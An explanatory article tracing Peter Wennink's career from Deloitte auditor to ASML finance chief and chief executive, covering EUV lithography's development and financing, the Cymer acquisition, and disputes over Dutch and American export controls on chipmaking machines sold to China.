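# Peter Wennink: from accountant to ASML chief executive

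## From Deloitte auditor to ASML's finance chief, to 2013

Peter Wennink (born 1957) is a Dutch accountant who worked as an auditor at Deloitte before spending 25 years at ASML, a company in Veldhoven, near Eindhoven, that builds the machines chipmakers use to print circuits. He was its chief financial officer from 1999 and its chief executive from July 2013 until April 2024. ASML became Europe's most valuable technology company largely because of one type of machine that nobody else sells, and the financing of that machine took shape while Wennink was chief financial officer.

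### What ASML sells

Lithography means printing circuit patterns on a silicon wafer with light. The machine sends light through or off a master copy of the pattern, shrinks the image and focuses it on a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. It then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the pattern again, until copies cover the wafer and one layer is complete. A finished chip takes 100 or more such rounds, by ASML's count. Chipmakers use the newest machines for the layers with the smallest features and older ones for the coarser layers.

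How fine the print can be depends mostly on two things, the wavelength of the light and the numerical aperture of the optics (roughly, how wide a cone of light they can collect). The rule, known as the Rayleigh criterion, is:

*smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

where k stands for everything else in the process.

Deep ultraviolet lithography, or DUV, is the older generation. Its most advanced machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Immersion, an idea from microscopy, refines DUV by replacing the air between lens and wafer with water, so that the same light prints finer detail. In its twentieth-anniversary history, ASML (2004) dates its first working immersion prototype to 2003. Erik Loopstra, one of the engineers on the team, admits there that he had expected it to fail.

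Extreme ultraviolet lithography, or EUV, uses light of 13.5 nanometres. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* gives a numerical aperture of 1.35 for the best DUV optics and 0.55 for the newest EUV optics. The formula then gives 143 nanometres times k for immersion and about 25 nanometres times k for EUV. For equal k, the EUV machine prints nearly six times finer despite its smaller aperture, because its wavelength is 14 times shorter.

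DUV still prints most layers of most chips. Where immersion is too coarse for a layer, a chipmaker can also split the pattern and print it in two passes, which engineers call double patterning. This takes more machine time per wafer.

### The auditor

Wennink spent over two decades in audit and consulting at Deloitte, the last part as a partner, according to *Peter Wennink*, a short profile by the European Round Table for Industry, an association of company heads. For five years he was a partner in the Amsterdam office, specialising in high technology. SEMICON Korea's *Peter Wennink* describes his specialism more narrowly, as makers of semiconductor equipment.

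Little is recorded about Wennink's training. In *ASML*, an October 2011 interview for a Dutch investors' magazine, Voorn gives his education only as *registeraccountant* (RA), the Dutch title for a fully qualified auditor, comparable to a chartered accountant. The standard biographies don't mention a school or a year of qualification. Two decades at Deloitte before 1999 would mean he started there at about 21, which suggests that he qualified on the job.

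Wennink came to know ASML as a client. Deloitte was the company's accounting partner when it went public in 1995, and Techzine's *ASML* traces his involvement to that work, though his exact role in it is unclear. Deloitte & Touche still audited ASML after he left the firm, including the accounts in the *Annual Report 2000*, for which he was by then responsible.

Wennink joined ASML in January 1999 and entered the Board of Management, the executives who run the company, in July, according to a company biography that Henderson (2026) reposted in *Peter Wennink Net Worth (2024)*. Voorn also counts his time in office from 1 July 1999, so the July date is solid. The January date comes only from the repost, though nothing contradicts it. Martin van den Brink, who ran technology and marketing and was born in the same year as Wennink, also joined the board in 1999.

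### Two downturns

Wennink arrived just before a boom. Sales rose from €1.2 billion in 1999 to €2.2 billion in 2000, and net profit rose from €81 million to €347 million. ASML borrowed heavily in his first year, raising $520 million through convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares. Its long-term debt nearly tripled during 1999, to €789 million.

Late in 2000 customers began to cancel orders. Sales dropped to €1.6 billion in 2001, recovered somewhat in 2002 and fell again to €1.5 billion in 2003, even though ASML had merged with Silicon Valley Group (SVG), an American competitor, in an all-share deal worth €1.8 billion. Prices fell by up to 30%. ASML laid off staff, closed one of SVG's former divisions and sold another. It issued a further $575 million of convertible bonds in 2001. The next year it called in an older issue worth €268 million, and the holders of more than 99%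 of those bonds took shares instead of cash. This removed the debt for almost no cash but diluted existing shareholders.

Research spending rose during the slump, from €236 million in 2000 to €324 million in 2002, or about 17% of sales. Some of the increase presumably came from SVG's own research. Doug Dunn, chief executive until 2004, did most of the public explaining in these years, so Wennink's contribution is hard to separate out. But the bond issues were part of his job, as was the effort Dunn describes to free cash from inventory and unpaid customer bills.

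The crisis of 2008 was shorter and much steeper. On 18 December ASML (2008) announced that it would cut about 1,000 jobs, more than a tenth of the workforce, mostly people on temporary contracts. Factories would shut for four weeks in total. Dutch staff went on shorter hours under a state scheme in which the unemployment fund paid part of their wages, provided they spent the idle time in training. ASML expected to save more than €50 million a quarter and promised to keep its key research programmes intact.

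The promise soon became expensive. ASML (2009) reported sales of €184 million for the first quarter of 2009, down from €919 million a year earlier. Research cost €118 million, or 64 cents for every euro of sales, and was only 7% lower than in the previous quarter. The company had the cash to do this. It freed more than €300 million from working capital (mainly stock and unpaid bills), ended the quarter with €1.15 billion in the bank, and arranged a €200 million loan from the European Investment Bank for its EUV work.

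In ASML's *Q1 FY2009 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2009), Wennink told analysts that fixed costs were about €280 million a quarter, made up of €120 million for the factory and service organisation and €160 million for research and overheads. He was aiming to keep 55 to 60 cents of each euro of sales after materials. Dividing the fixed costs by that margin gives a break-even point of roughly €470 million to €510 million in quarterly sales. The third-quarter results fit this estimate reasonably well, with a net profit of €20 million on sales of €555 million. For the whole of 2009, ASML (2010) reported a 46% fall in sales and a net loss of €151 million, but it still had just over €1 billion in cash.

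In a farewell speech to Wennink in April 2024, which the Government of the Netherlands published, Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte gave him personal credit for this, saying that ASML had kept investing in innovation under his financial leadership despite the redundancies. The occasion called for praise, and Eric Meurice, chief executive since October 2004, had announced the policy at the time. But Wennink, as finance chief, was responsible for keeping enough cash to pay for it.

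### How low can orders go?

By October 2011 investors were worried about a repeat. ASML had booked €514 million in new machine orders in the third quarter, and Voorn asked Wennink whether that was the bottom. Wennink said this was hard to predict, and that it was more useful to ask how much customers needed to spend just to keep their technology advancing.

His answer was an average of €600 million a quarter for machines, plus €150 million for service and upgrades. He said the total of €750 million was a kind of maintenance of the technology. On top of that, all customers spent on extra capacity in a strong upturn, but only the richer ones did in a moderate one. The thinking is that a chipmaker can put off a new factory, but if it skips a generation of technology, its chips will be worse and more expensive than its competitors'.

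For contrast, he recalled that sales in the first quarter of 2009 were €180 million, with €130 million from service and just €50 million, "virtually zero", from machines. He remembered the total correctly but not the split, which was published as €101 million for machines and €83 million for service. Machine sales had therefore fallen to about a sixth of his supposed minimum, rather than the twelfth his numbers imply.

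On either version, customers in 2009 stopped buying what they supposedly could not do without. Wennink said that the fall of the bank Lehman Brothers had cut them off from money, that they held on to their cash for about six months, and that the underlying demand was still there in 2011. This seems fair, but it means that the €750 million is better understood as a level to which spending returns than as a floor. An earlier forecast gives that reading some support. In April 2009 ASML used the same kind of model to predict that quarterly sales would return to €400 million to €500 million in the second half of that year, and actual sales were slightly higher, at €555 million and €581 million. The 2011 figure was not tested in this way before Wennink became chief executive, because quarterly sales stayed well above it, at about €1.2 billion for most of 2012 and €892 million in early 2013.

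### The customers buy in

EUV was late and needed more than steady income. Chipmakers had good reason to want it sooner. In ASML's *Q2 FY2012 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2012), Wennink explains that a 28-nanometre chip needed double patterning on one or two layers, and a 20-nanometre chip on about ten. In the short run this was good business for ASML, which sold the immersion machines, but chipmakers faced growing costs.

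On 9 July 2012 ASML announced that its largest customers could buy up to 25% of its shares if they also helped to pay for research (ASML, 2012). Intel, the American chipmaker, signed first. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, followed with an investment of €838 million (ASML, 2012). Samsung of South Korea completed the programme on 27 August (ASML, 2012).

| Customer | Stake | Paid for shares | Pledged for research, 2013–2017 |
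|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | about €2.51 billion | €829 million |
| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | about €275 million |
| Samsung | 3% | €503 million | €276 million |
| Total | 23% | €3.85 billion | €1.38 billion |

The two sums of money went to different places. ASML passed the whole €3.85 billion on to its other shareholders through what it called a synthetic buyback, a cash payment combined with a reduction in the number of shares. ASML (2012) set the terms at €9.18 per share, with 77 new shares for every 100 old ones. Someone with 100 shares therefore received €918 and ended up with 77 shares. That works out at €39.91 for each of the 23 shares that disappeared, the same price that Intel and the others had paid.

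ASML did keep the research money, which averaged €276 million a year, close to half of its own research costs of about €145 million a quarter. Not all of it was for EUV. Two-thirds of Intel's pledge, or €553 million, was for machines to handle wafers of 450 millimetres instead of the usual 300, a project that ASML paused in November 2013.

The customers took on a good deal of the risk. ASML (2012) warned investors that the research might fail, or might succeed without winning customers over. A foundation would hold the customers' shares, which they could not freely sell and which carried votes only in extraordinary circumstances. Meurice promised the results of the research to every chipmaker without restriction, so Intel was in effect helping to pay for its competitors' machines as well as its own. It had also committed to advance orders. In return, it could hope to get EUV earlier and to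 gain on its shares if the technology worked.

ASML's existing shareholders gave up part of that gain. They parted with 23% of their holdings at an average of recent market prices, with no premium. They took the cash before anyone knew whether EUV would succeed, which reduced both their risk and their possible gain. The company still had to find the engineers and deliver the machines. The plan also needed shareholder approval. A refusal would have left Intel with 9.99% of the shares and its 450-millimetre commitment, but no customer would have owed anything for EUV. Shareholders approved the plan on 7 September.

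Wennink's role in designing the programme is only partly clear. Meurice spoke for the company in the announcement, while Wennink explained the programme in a video interview. None of the releases names the person who designed it. The best clue is probably the buyback. ASML had used a similar structure to return about €1 billion to shareholders in 2007, when Wennink was already finance chief, so he knew the mechanism well. *Peter Wennink*, an undated hall-of-fame entry on a TechInsights website, claims that EUV would have been impossible as a business without him, but it gives no details, and it's hard to know how much weight to put on it.

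### Buying the light source

The main obstacle to EUV in 2012 was light. Without a brighter source the machines were far too slow for a factory, and the source came from a supplier, Cymer of San Diego. On 17 October ASML (2012) announced that it would buy Cymer for €1.95 billion. The same release gives an idea of how far there was to go:

| | Source power | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| At customers' sites | up to 11 watts | up to 7 |
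| In the laboratory | 30 watts | 18 |
| Target for 2014 production | 105 watts | 69 |

Progress was also slower than management had expected. In July Meurice had told analysts that the new machine would process about 30 wafers an hour even with bad luck. In October he conceded that he had hoped to demonstrate about 40 by then. He argued that one company would progress faster than two, because the engineers would no longer duplicate each other's work or guard their own patents and know-how.

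Wennink's role is much better documented in the Cymer purchase than in the customer deal. In ASML's *Q3 FY2012 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2012), an analyst asks how ASML arrived at its bid, and Meurice hands the question to Wennink. He answers that ASML valued Cymer as two businesses. One made light sources for DUV machines and had a large, dependable service income, and a significant part of the price was based on it. The other was EUV, where a lot still had to go right. Compared with Cymer's recent share price, the result implied a premium of 50% to 60%, which he considered normal for a strategic purchase. Only part of the €1.95 billion price therefore depended on EUV. If the EUV light source had failed, ASML would still have owned a profitable supplier of DUV light sources.

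Cymer's shareholders would receive $20 in cash and 1.1502 ASML shares for each share they held. Wennink stressed that most of the price was in shares. The former Cymer shareholders would therefore also gain or lose depending on how EUV fared. Wennink expected the purchase to reduce ASML's earnings per share by up to 5% in the first year and to raise them by up to 5% after two years, before accounting adjustments. Meurice added that the customers' research money and their backing as shareholders had made the purchase much easier.

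ASML promised to run Cymer's commercial business as an independent division and to keep supplying light sources to all customers at arm's length, which mattered to competing machine makers that bought from Cymer. ASML (2013) announced on 26 May 2013 that South Korea had given the last regulatory approval. Five weeks later, Wennink succeeded Meurice as chief executive while the light source was still well short of its target.

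## Chief executive during the commercial rollout of EUV, 2013–2024

### Two presidents

ASML (2013) announced its new leadership on 17 April 2013 with its first-quarter results. Meurice's contract was to end the following year. The Supervisory Board, which appoints and oversees the executives, had considered internal and external candidates and chosen two insiders. From 1 July, Wennink would be president and chief executive, and Martin van den Brink president and chief technology officer. Wennink would also remain finance chief until the company found a successor, and Meurice would stay on as an adviser until March 2014. The board gave continuity as its main reason for the appointments.

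In his farewell speech, Rutte described how the double appointment came about. Both men had been candidates for the top job, and each said he wanted it but would stay if the other got it. They then suggested doing the job together. Rutte was speaking at a ceremony eleven years later, and ASML did not mention a joint proposal in 2013. But the outline is credible, because when ASML (2023) announced that both would retire, it called them co-presidents, and Van den Brink spoke of having co-led the company with Wennink.

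The arrangement also suited the board. Paul van Gerven, in *With Fouquet, ASML opts for continuity*, recalls a saying in Dutch high tech that you should sell your ASML shares if Van den Brink leaves. If the board had made Wennink sole chief executive, it would have had to rely on Van den Brink's word that he would stay.

Van den Brink ran development, while Wennink looked after the finances and acted as the company's diplomat and figurehead, according to *Christophe Fouquet's ASML must reinvent itself*, a commentary in the Dutch technology magazine Bits&Chips. Rutte describes a similar split but adds that in practice they ran the company together. Customers dealt with both men. Van den Brink developed machines around customers' needs, and Wennink handled delivery dates, payment and expectations. Wennink also dealt with governments and tried to keep in touch with the staff. When he was in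 the country, he had breakfast in the company restaurant at 7.30 every morning.

### How an EUV machine works

To make the light, a generator shoots tiny droplets of molten tin through a vacuum chamber, about 50,000 a second, and a powerful carbon dioxide laser hits each one twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The plasma gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres in all directions. A curved mirror collects part of this light and sends it into the main body of the machine, where more mirrors shape the beam and direct it at the mask, the master copy of the pattern. The mask is also a mirror, with dark areas that absorb the light. A last set of mirrors shrinks the reflected image and focuses it on the wafer, which moves in step with the mask.

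The machine uses mirrors because glass lenses absorb EUV light. Air absorbs it too, so the light has to travel to the wafer through a vacuum. Even the best mirrors for this wavelength lose about 30% of the light at each reflection. After ten reflections less than 3% is left, so the source has to be very strong for a useful amount to reach the wafer.

### Wafers per day

By April 2013 the newest EUV machine, the NXE:3300B, could print details of 13 nanometres in a single pass. It could not yet print enough wafers to pay its way. For a chipmaker the figure that matters is:

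*wafers per day = wafers per hour × 24 × share of time in operation*

The power of the light source largely determines how many wafers the machine can expose per hour, because a brighter source exposes each wafer faster. The share of time the machine is running depends on how often it breaks down and how long repairs and maintenance take.

When Wennink's appointment was announced, the EUV light source had reached 55 watts, enough for 43 wafers an hour, or more than 1,000 a day if it ran around the clock. A year later, according to ASML, Wennink said customers typically wanted 100 wafers a day to start developing a process and then an average of 500 a day to test it for production. By the autumn of 2014, every installed NXE:3300B was capable of more than 500 a day, and ASML reported that two customers had confirmed this in 24-hour endurance tests.

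ASML (2015) reported that by the end of 2014 the source had run at 80 watts for a full day at a customer's site. This was well short of the 105 watts ASML had planned for production in 2014, but enough for the 500 wafers a day. That is 21 wafers an hour, about half the rate ASML had quoted for a weaker source in 2013. Stoppages and maintenance presumably accounted for much of the difference.

In 2015 an ASML EUV machine passed 1,000 wafers a day, and the next model then passed 1,250. Most machines were now available more than 70% of the time over four weeks, and the best more than 80%. A machine with 70% availability is out of production for about two days a week. In 2017 ASML demonstrated 125 wafers an hour, which would give 2,100 a day at 70% availability. Hourly rates are only roughly comparable between models, because they are based on an assumed amount of light per wafer, which ASML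 has changed.

The date for volume production kept slipping, and EUV ended up about three years behind Meurice's plan. In April 2013 Meurice still expected volume production in 2015. In 2014 Wennink promised that machines would be productive enough in 2016. In January 2018 ASML wrote that customers planned to start in 2018 and 2019 (ASML, 2018), and in April it cited customers who had publicly discussed starting before the end of the year (ASML, 2018). Bits&Chips puts the turning point around 2018, when Apple and TSMC decided to make the next generation of iPhone chips with EUV.

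Bloomberg nevertheless dates the introduction of EUV to 2016. ASML had shipped its first EUV machine for customers' development work in 2010 and the first NXE:3300B in 2013. The date most likely refers to the year for which Wennink had promised machines fit for volume production. It's a reasonable date for the product, but chipmakers didn't use EUV in volume production until 2018.

Use then grew quickly. During 2017, the total wafers customers had exposed on the newer EUV machines passed 1.4 million. By the end of 2020, ASML (2021) counted 26 million for all its EUV machines, 9 million of them in the last quarter. ASML had just shipped its hundredth EUV machine. If all hundred were in use, each exposed an average of just under 1,000 wafers a day that quarter, about a third of what a machine would expose running nonstop at 125 an hour. Some machines were new or were used for development, so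 this average isn't a fair measure of reliability.

Reliability remained a weak point. According to Bits&Chips, Meurice had tried to get the engineers to build identical, dependable machines, and largely failed. Van den Brink, to whom Wennink left development, wanted the next machine ready on time and had little patience for the processes that reliability required. ASML gave those processes more attention only in the last years of the co-presidency. Bits&Chips thinks Van den Brink's priority was right, because the Japanese competitor Nikon put reliability first and lost the market.

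### EUV as a business

EUV accounted for little of ASML's sales for several years. The numbers for 2016 and 2017 are for machines shipped, while those for the other years are for machines ASML counted as sold, which could happen some months after shipment.

| Year | EUV machines | ASML's total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1 | €5.2 billion |
| 2014 | 5 | €5.9 billion |
| 2015 | 1 | €6.3 billion |
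| 2016 | 4 | €6.8 billion |
| 2017 | 10 | €9.1 billion |
| 2020 | 31 | €14.0 billion |
| 2021 | 42 | €18.6 billion |
| 2022 | 40 | €21.2 billion |
| 2023 | 53 | €27.6 billion |

EUV sales first exceeded €1.1 billion in 2017, and ASML planned to ship 20 EUV machines in 2018. The Elec, a Korean electronics news site, gives EUV's share of sales as 31% in 2019 and 43% in 2020. These shares match ASML's accounts only if they exclude service and upgrades, and on that basis EUV sales were about €2.8 billion in 2019. ASML reported EUV sales of €4.5 billion for 2020, or about €145 million per machine.

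EUV made up about 44% of ASML's machine sales in 2020, and 32% of all sales. Fortune put its share of machine sales that year at 66%, but that was the share for the third quarter. Roger Dassen, by then chief financial officer, gives the quarterly figure in ASML's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2020) and adds that EUV had overtaken DUV for the first time. ASML's *Form 6-K* (2020) puts machine sales for the quarter at €3.1 billion, and 66% of that is the €2 billion from 14 EUV machines that Wennink mentioned on the same call. The quarter was unusual because four of the 14 had shipped in the second quarter, but ASML could count them as sold only after customers had tested them on site.

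EUV took longer to become profitable than to sell. Up to 2015 EUV machines added nothing to ASML's gross profit, so a year with fewer EUV sales improved the company's margin. ASML also deferred part of the revenue from each machine until the machine met the performance milestones in the contract. In October 2020 Wennink said that EUV machines were on track for a gross margin of at least 40%, that EUV service had just started to break even, and that he expected margins similar to those of DUV in two to three years. By this measure, EUV became a normal commercial product around 2020, seven years after he took over.

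ASML was by then already developing the next generation. In 2023 it shipped the first modules of the EXE:5000, the first High-NA (high numerical aperture) machine, according to its *2023 Annual Report*. The machine's wider optics raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which by the Rayleigh criterion makes the smallest printable feature about 40 percent smaller, other factors being equal. The financial benefit is less certain. Bits&Chips cites an analyst who thought that printing a layer in several passes with ordinary EUV would probably be cheaper than a single pass with High-NA.

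### Wennink's decisions

The best evidence of Wennink's own contribution is how he managed expectations. Splitting the goal into 100 wafers a day, then 500, then enough for production let customers check progress every few months and gave ASML targets it could meet while the full machine was late. TSMC ordered two machines for production soon after ASML reached 500 wafers a day. The approach didn't always work. Wennink had aimed to count eight EUV machines as sold in 2014, but ASML could count only five.

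Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of lenses and mirrors, and ASML has warned investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss ended the relationship. In November 2016, ASML agreed to pay €1 billion for 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes these optics, and to help pay for the development of High-NA. The deal secured ASML's supply and gave Zeiss money to invest years before High-NA could earn anything. Wennink was responsible for the deal as chief executive, but it served Van den Brink's technical plans at least as much as his own aims, and it's unclear which of them first proposed it.

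In the third quarter of 2020, a customer postponed its next generation of chips, and ASML booked net orders for only four EUV machines. Wennink still had suppliers prepare for 40 to 45 machines in 2021, and perhaps as many as 50. He argued that demand lost at one chipmaker tends to reappear later at another, so ASML would need the capacity even though the orders had not yet come in.

ASML produced 42 EUV machines in 2021, which supports him. However, his forecast of low double-digit sales growth was much too cautious. Total sales rose by 33%, with especially strong demand for machines that make older types of chips.

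During the 2023 downturn, Wennink used ASML's cash to support its customers. In his last letter to stakeholders in the company's annual report, he wrote that ASML had spent a significant part of its operating cash flow on giving customers longer to pay, because their own cash flow was negative. He also urged suppliers to keep investing, since he expected growth to return from 2025. ASML could afford this, as it ended the year with €39 billion in unfilled orders, about 17 months of sales. It had similarly kept up its research through the 2009 slump, but in 2023 it supported other companies as well.

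### Ten years of growth

| | At the start | At the end | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual sales (2013, 2023) | €5.2 billion | €27.6 billion | 5.3 |
| Research spending (2013, 2023) | €0.9 billion | €4.0 billion | 4.5 |
| Staff (April 2013, 2023) | 8,625 | 42,416 | 4.9 |
| Market value (2013, April 2024) | €27 billion | €333 billion | 12.3 |

The staff figures overstate the growth somewhat, because the 8,625 includes only payroll employees, while the later figure seems to include people on temporary contracts. ASML hired 4,129 payroll employees in 2023 and put this at 11% of the payroll, which implies a payroll of about 37,500, a little over four times the earlier figure. Some of the growth also came from buying companies such as Cymer.

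The market values are from Bloomberg and give an increase of more than 1,100 per cent, whereas Rutte said the value had risen by 900 per cent. The most likely explanation is that he used an earlier end date. A rise of 900 per cent from €27 billion gives €270 billion, about what ASML was worth at the end of 2023, before its shares climbed further in early 2024.

On either figure, ASML's value grew far more than its sales. Investors valued the company at about five times annual sales in 2013 and twelve times in 2024. Better margins explain part of this increase, as gross profit rose from 41.5% of sales to 51.3%. The rest mostly reflects investors' expectations of future growth, which a chief executive can influence but doesn't control.

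Wennink's success was only partly due to EUV, although Bloomberg attributes it to that technology. Annual sales rose by €8.7 billion between 2013 and 2020, with about half of the increase coming from EUV machines and the rest from DUV machines, service and upgrades. In 2023 ASML still sold 396 DUV machines, compared with 53 EUV machines.

### Who made EUV succeed?

In its hall-of-fame entry for Wennink, TechInsights, a firm that analyses chips and the chip industry, makes the strongest claim for him, that the business side of EUV depended on him. The firm acknowledges that engineering was critical, but argues that very few people could have managed such a complex business model and that handling the expectations of everyone involved was an enormous task. The staged targets of 2014 support the point about expectations. The claim that the business side depended on Wennink goes much further,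 and it's hard to see how anyone could establish it.

Others give the main credit to Van den Brink. Eindhoven University of Technology wrote, when it awarded him an honorary doctorate, that ASML owed its technological successes mainly to his leadership (TU/e, 2024). The university was honouring him, so its praise is no more neutral than that of a hall of fame. Bits&Chips ranks his achievement above that of the founders of Philips, and recalls that leading experts had openly doubted whether EUV would ever work. Both judgements are about the technology, so they are in principle compatible with TechInsights' claim about the business.

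Wennink usually credited ASML's suppliers. According to Brainport Eindhoven, he used a farewell for the mayor of Eindhoven to call ASML a "collaborative knowledge network" that looks for partners who can do a task better than it can. He gave this as the main reason for its market share of more than 90% in the most advanced machines. The remark was tactful before a local audience, but ASML's dependence on Zeiss shows that it was also true. In his last annual letter, he also thanked customers for their patience. They had helped pay for the research since 2012 and then waited for years.

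The best argument that Wennink was not indispensable seems to be that customers needed a less expensive alternative to double patterning and no other company was offering an EUV machine. Once ASML's machine could print enough wafers, chipmakers would probably have bought it from any competent management. It was harder to keep the company's finances and its customers' confidence intact until then. Strong sales of immersion machines helped a great deal, and ASML reported record sales in 2015 even though only one of the 169 machines it sold was an EUV machine. Wennink's job was easier than it looks from the EUV figures alone, though he still had to persuade customers and suppliers to keep investing in a machine that was three years late.

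## Disputes over exports to China and Dutch business policy, 2018–2024

### What ASML could sell to China

Because only ASML made EUV machines, the Dutch government could keep them out of China by withholding an export licence. American officials began pressing it to do so in 2018, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), and ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer there. The Dutch government seems to have avoided refusing the licence outright at first. Some time later, Wennink said in Bloomberg's *US-China tech war* that ASML's application was still with the government and that talks continued.

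In October 2022 the United States introduced much broader controls on chips, design software and chipmaking machines, and the Netherlands followed with narrower ones. On 8 March 2023 the Dutch government announced that the most advanced immersion machines would need an export licence. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), ASML took this to mean the NXT:2000i and later models, which the final rules confirmed in June.

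| Date | Machines | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | EUV | Sales restricted, none to China |
| 1 September 2023 | Immersion, NXT:2000i and later | Dutch licence for every shipment, decided case by case |
| Mid-November 2023 | Some less advanced immersion machines | American restrictions for a limited number of advanced Chinese factories |
| 1 January 2024 | NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i | ASML announces that the Dutch government has partly revoked a licence for 2023 |
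| 7 September 2024 | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Dutch licence replaces an American one |

The dates for September 2023 and September 2024 come from two ASML statements, *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) and *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). ASML called the 2024 change technical because the two older models already needed US government permission.

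Deliveries of advanced immersion machines continued for a few months after September 2023. Chinese customers knew not to expect licences from 1 January 2024, ThePrint (2024) reported, but the government withdrew part of an existing licence before the end of 2023. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) mentions only "a small number of customers in China" and gives no reason. DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) gives a price of €80 million to €90 million per machine and, citing Bloomberg, says the withdrawal followed American pressure. Bloomberg also reported that American officials had asked ASML directly to halt shipments it had already scheduled. The Dutch press described the rule from January as a formal ban. It was legally still a licence requirement, but the difference was small for Chinese chipmakers that wanted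 these machines.

ASML expected the controls to affect up to 15% of its China sales in 2024, according to Bloomberg. The effect on total sales depended on China's share of them. Fortune (2023) put that share at 15% in February 2023, while ASML expected it to be almost half in the second half of that year. On those shares, the affected sales would be between 2% and 7% of the company's total, which helps explain why ASML kept telling investors that it expected no material effect. Some of the jump in Chinese sales probably came from chipmakers buying while they still could.

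### Wennink's case against the controls

Wennink gave the clearest version of his argument in an interview for Bloomberg's *U.S. Sanctions Push China to Create Own Chip Tech* (2023). Put as premises and a conclusion, it goes roughly like this:

1. Chinese chipmakers have to compete with foreign ones, so they want to buy the best machines, which are foreign.
2. If they can't buy these machines, they will develop their own.
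3. They can succeed in principle, because "the laws of physics in China are the same as here".
4. The more pressure other countries apply, the more effort China will put in.
5. China will therefore get there in the end, and the controls may create the competitor that Washington wants to prevent.

The third premise shows only that success is possible. Nikon worked under the same laws of physics in Japan and still lost the market to ASML. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, specifically on how much effort the controls add to what China would have made anyway. Beijing already wanted its own chip industry. Wennink said that it would take time "but ultimately they will get there", a prediction that is hard to refute because he gave no date.

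Wennink also made an argument about cost. He had warned at an earlier online industry event that the United States would lose $80 billion to $100 billion in sales and 125,000 jobs if it ended all chip business with China, figures he attributed to the US Commerce Department. He added that foreign companies would eventually be shut out of one of the largest chip markets. The controls on ASML were much narrower than the total break described in that estimate.

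His third complaint was that the controls were unfair, because American companies could still sell China chips made on EUV machines while ASML could not sell it the machines. *ASML CEO Wennink calls fairness of US export controls into question*, by van Gerven, summarises the interview he gave on this to the Dutch newspaper NRC. He also pointed out that the EUV ban had brought American toolmakers extra business. Without EUV, China's leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, had to print fine layers in several passes, which takes more deposition and etching machines, and American firms make most of those. His complaint about who bears the policy's costs seems reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether the policy works.

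In July 2024, after his retirement, Wennink said on Dutch radio that the debate over exports to China rested on ideology and not on "facts or content or numbers or data". Sterling (2024), in *Former ASML CEO says US-China chip fight will continue*, reports that he had lobbied where he could against tighter controls, and had also complained to senior Chinese politicians when he felt that China wasn't respecting ASML's intellectual property. He said ASML had had customers and staff in China for 30 years, "so you also have obligations". He suspected that some people in Washington saw him as a friend of China, and replied that he was a friend to his customers, suppliers, employees and shareholders.

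### The security case and other replies

The American government wanted to stop China from using, making and developing high-end chips, according to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability*, a legal summary of the 2022 rules. Such chips are used in weapons and artificial intelligence. Because China might otherwise make its own chips, the controls also covered chipmaking machines, for which China had no substitute of equal quality.

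Overclock3D's *ASML responds to the Netherlands' new Chip Export Restrictions* reported that the Dutch government justified its 2023 export rules on "national and international security grounds" and did not name China. The rules were part of a wider shift in Dutch policy from economic efficiency towards economic security, which Clingendael's *Technological De-risking in Netherlands-China Relations* describes. In 2016, Chinese investors could buy a majority of the Dutch chip company Nexperia without controversy, but when Nexperia bought the chip company Nowi in late 2022, the government reviewed the purchase under a new investment law that applied retroactively.

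This case can hold even if Wennink is right about the long run. Reuters describes the American aim as keeping China at least a generation behind, and a government with that aim may consider a ten-year delay worthwhile even if China later catches up. The dispute is then whether losing access to foreign machines slows China down more than its extra effort speeds it up. That is a factual question, so Wennink's remark about ideology was too sweeping, although facts alone can't settle how much economic damage a given delay is worth.

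Critics could also say that Wennink was defending ASML's sales. TechSpot noted after the radio interview that the company had a vested interest in keeping the peace. A large and growing part of its revenue came from China, and Wennink came close to admitting this interest when he talked about balancing stakeholders. His prediction could still be right, but the interest is a good reason to check it against other evidence.

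Others thought the controls came too late. In 2023 Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, brought out a smartphone to rival the iPhone. Bloomberg reported that its chips were made with ASML immersion machines and tools from two American suppliers. Machines that China already owned could therefore produce a fairly advanced chip. The phone is weak evidence for Wennink's argument, however, because China had bought the lithography machines rather than built them. A supporter of controls could even cite it as a reason to act earlier and more broadly. By mid-2024 the United States was also trying to stop ASML from servicing machines it had already sold in China.

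Calling the restrictions "too late" is also an exaggeration. Three people with knowledge of the Chinese programme told Reuters in 2025 that the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

### Chinese machines in 2025 and 2026

The most striking evidence for Wennink's view came in December 2025, when Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The main weakness was the optics, because the researchers could not get mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first working prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips.

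China had help that ASML did not have, because former ASML engineers reverse-engineered the company's machines. The project also took parts from older ASML equipment and bought others second-hand. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML employee, told Reuters that the project was technically feasible and "just a question of timeline", which is close to Wennink's own view. Wennink had also worried about leaks. In March 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that ASML's spending on security and protecting its know-how was rising by a "significant double-digit" percentage every year, Fortune (2023) reported.

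China was further along with immersion machines. The Straits Times (2026), in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*, reports that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, was starting series production in July 2026, with about five machines planned for that year and roughly 20 for 2027. The source who named the company also said that the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts cautioned that making a handful of machines was very different from making ones that run reliably through thousands of wafers.

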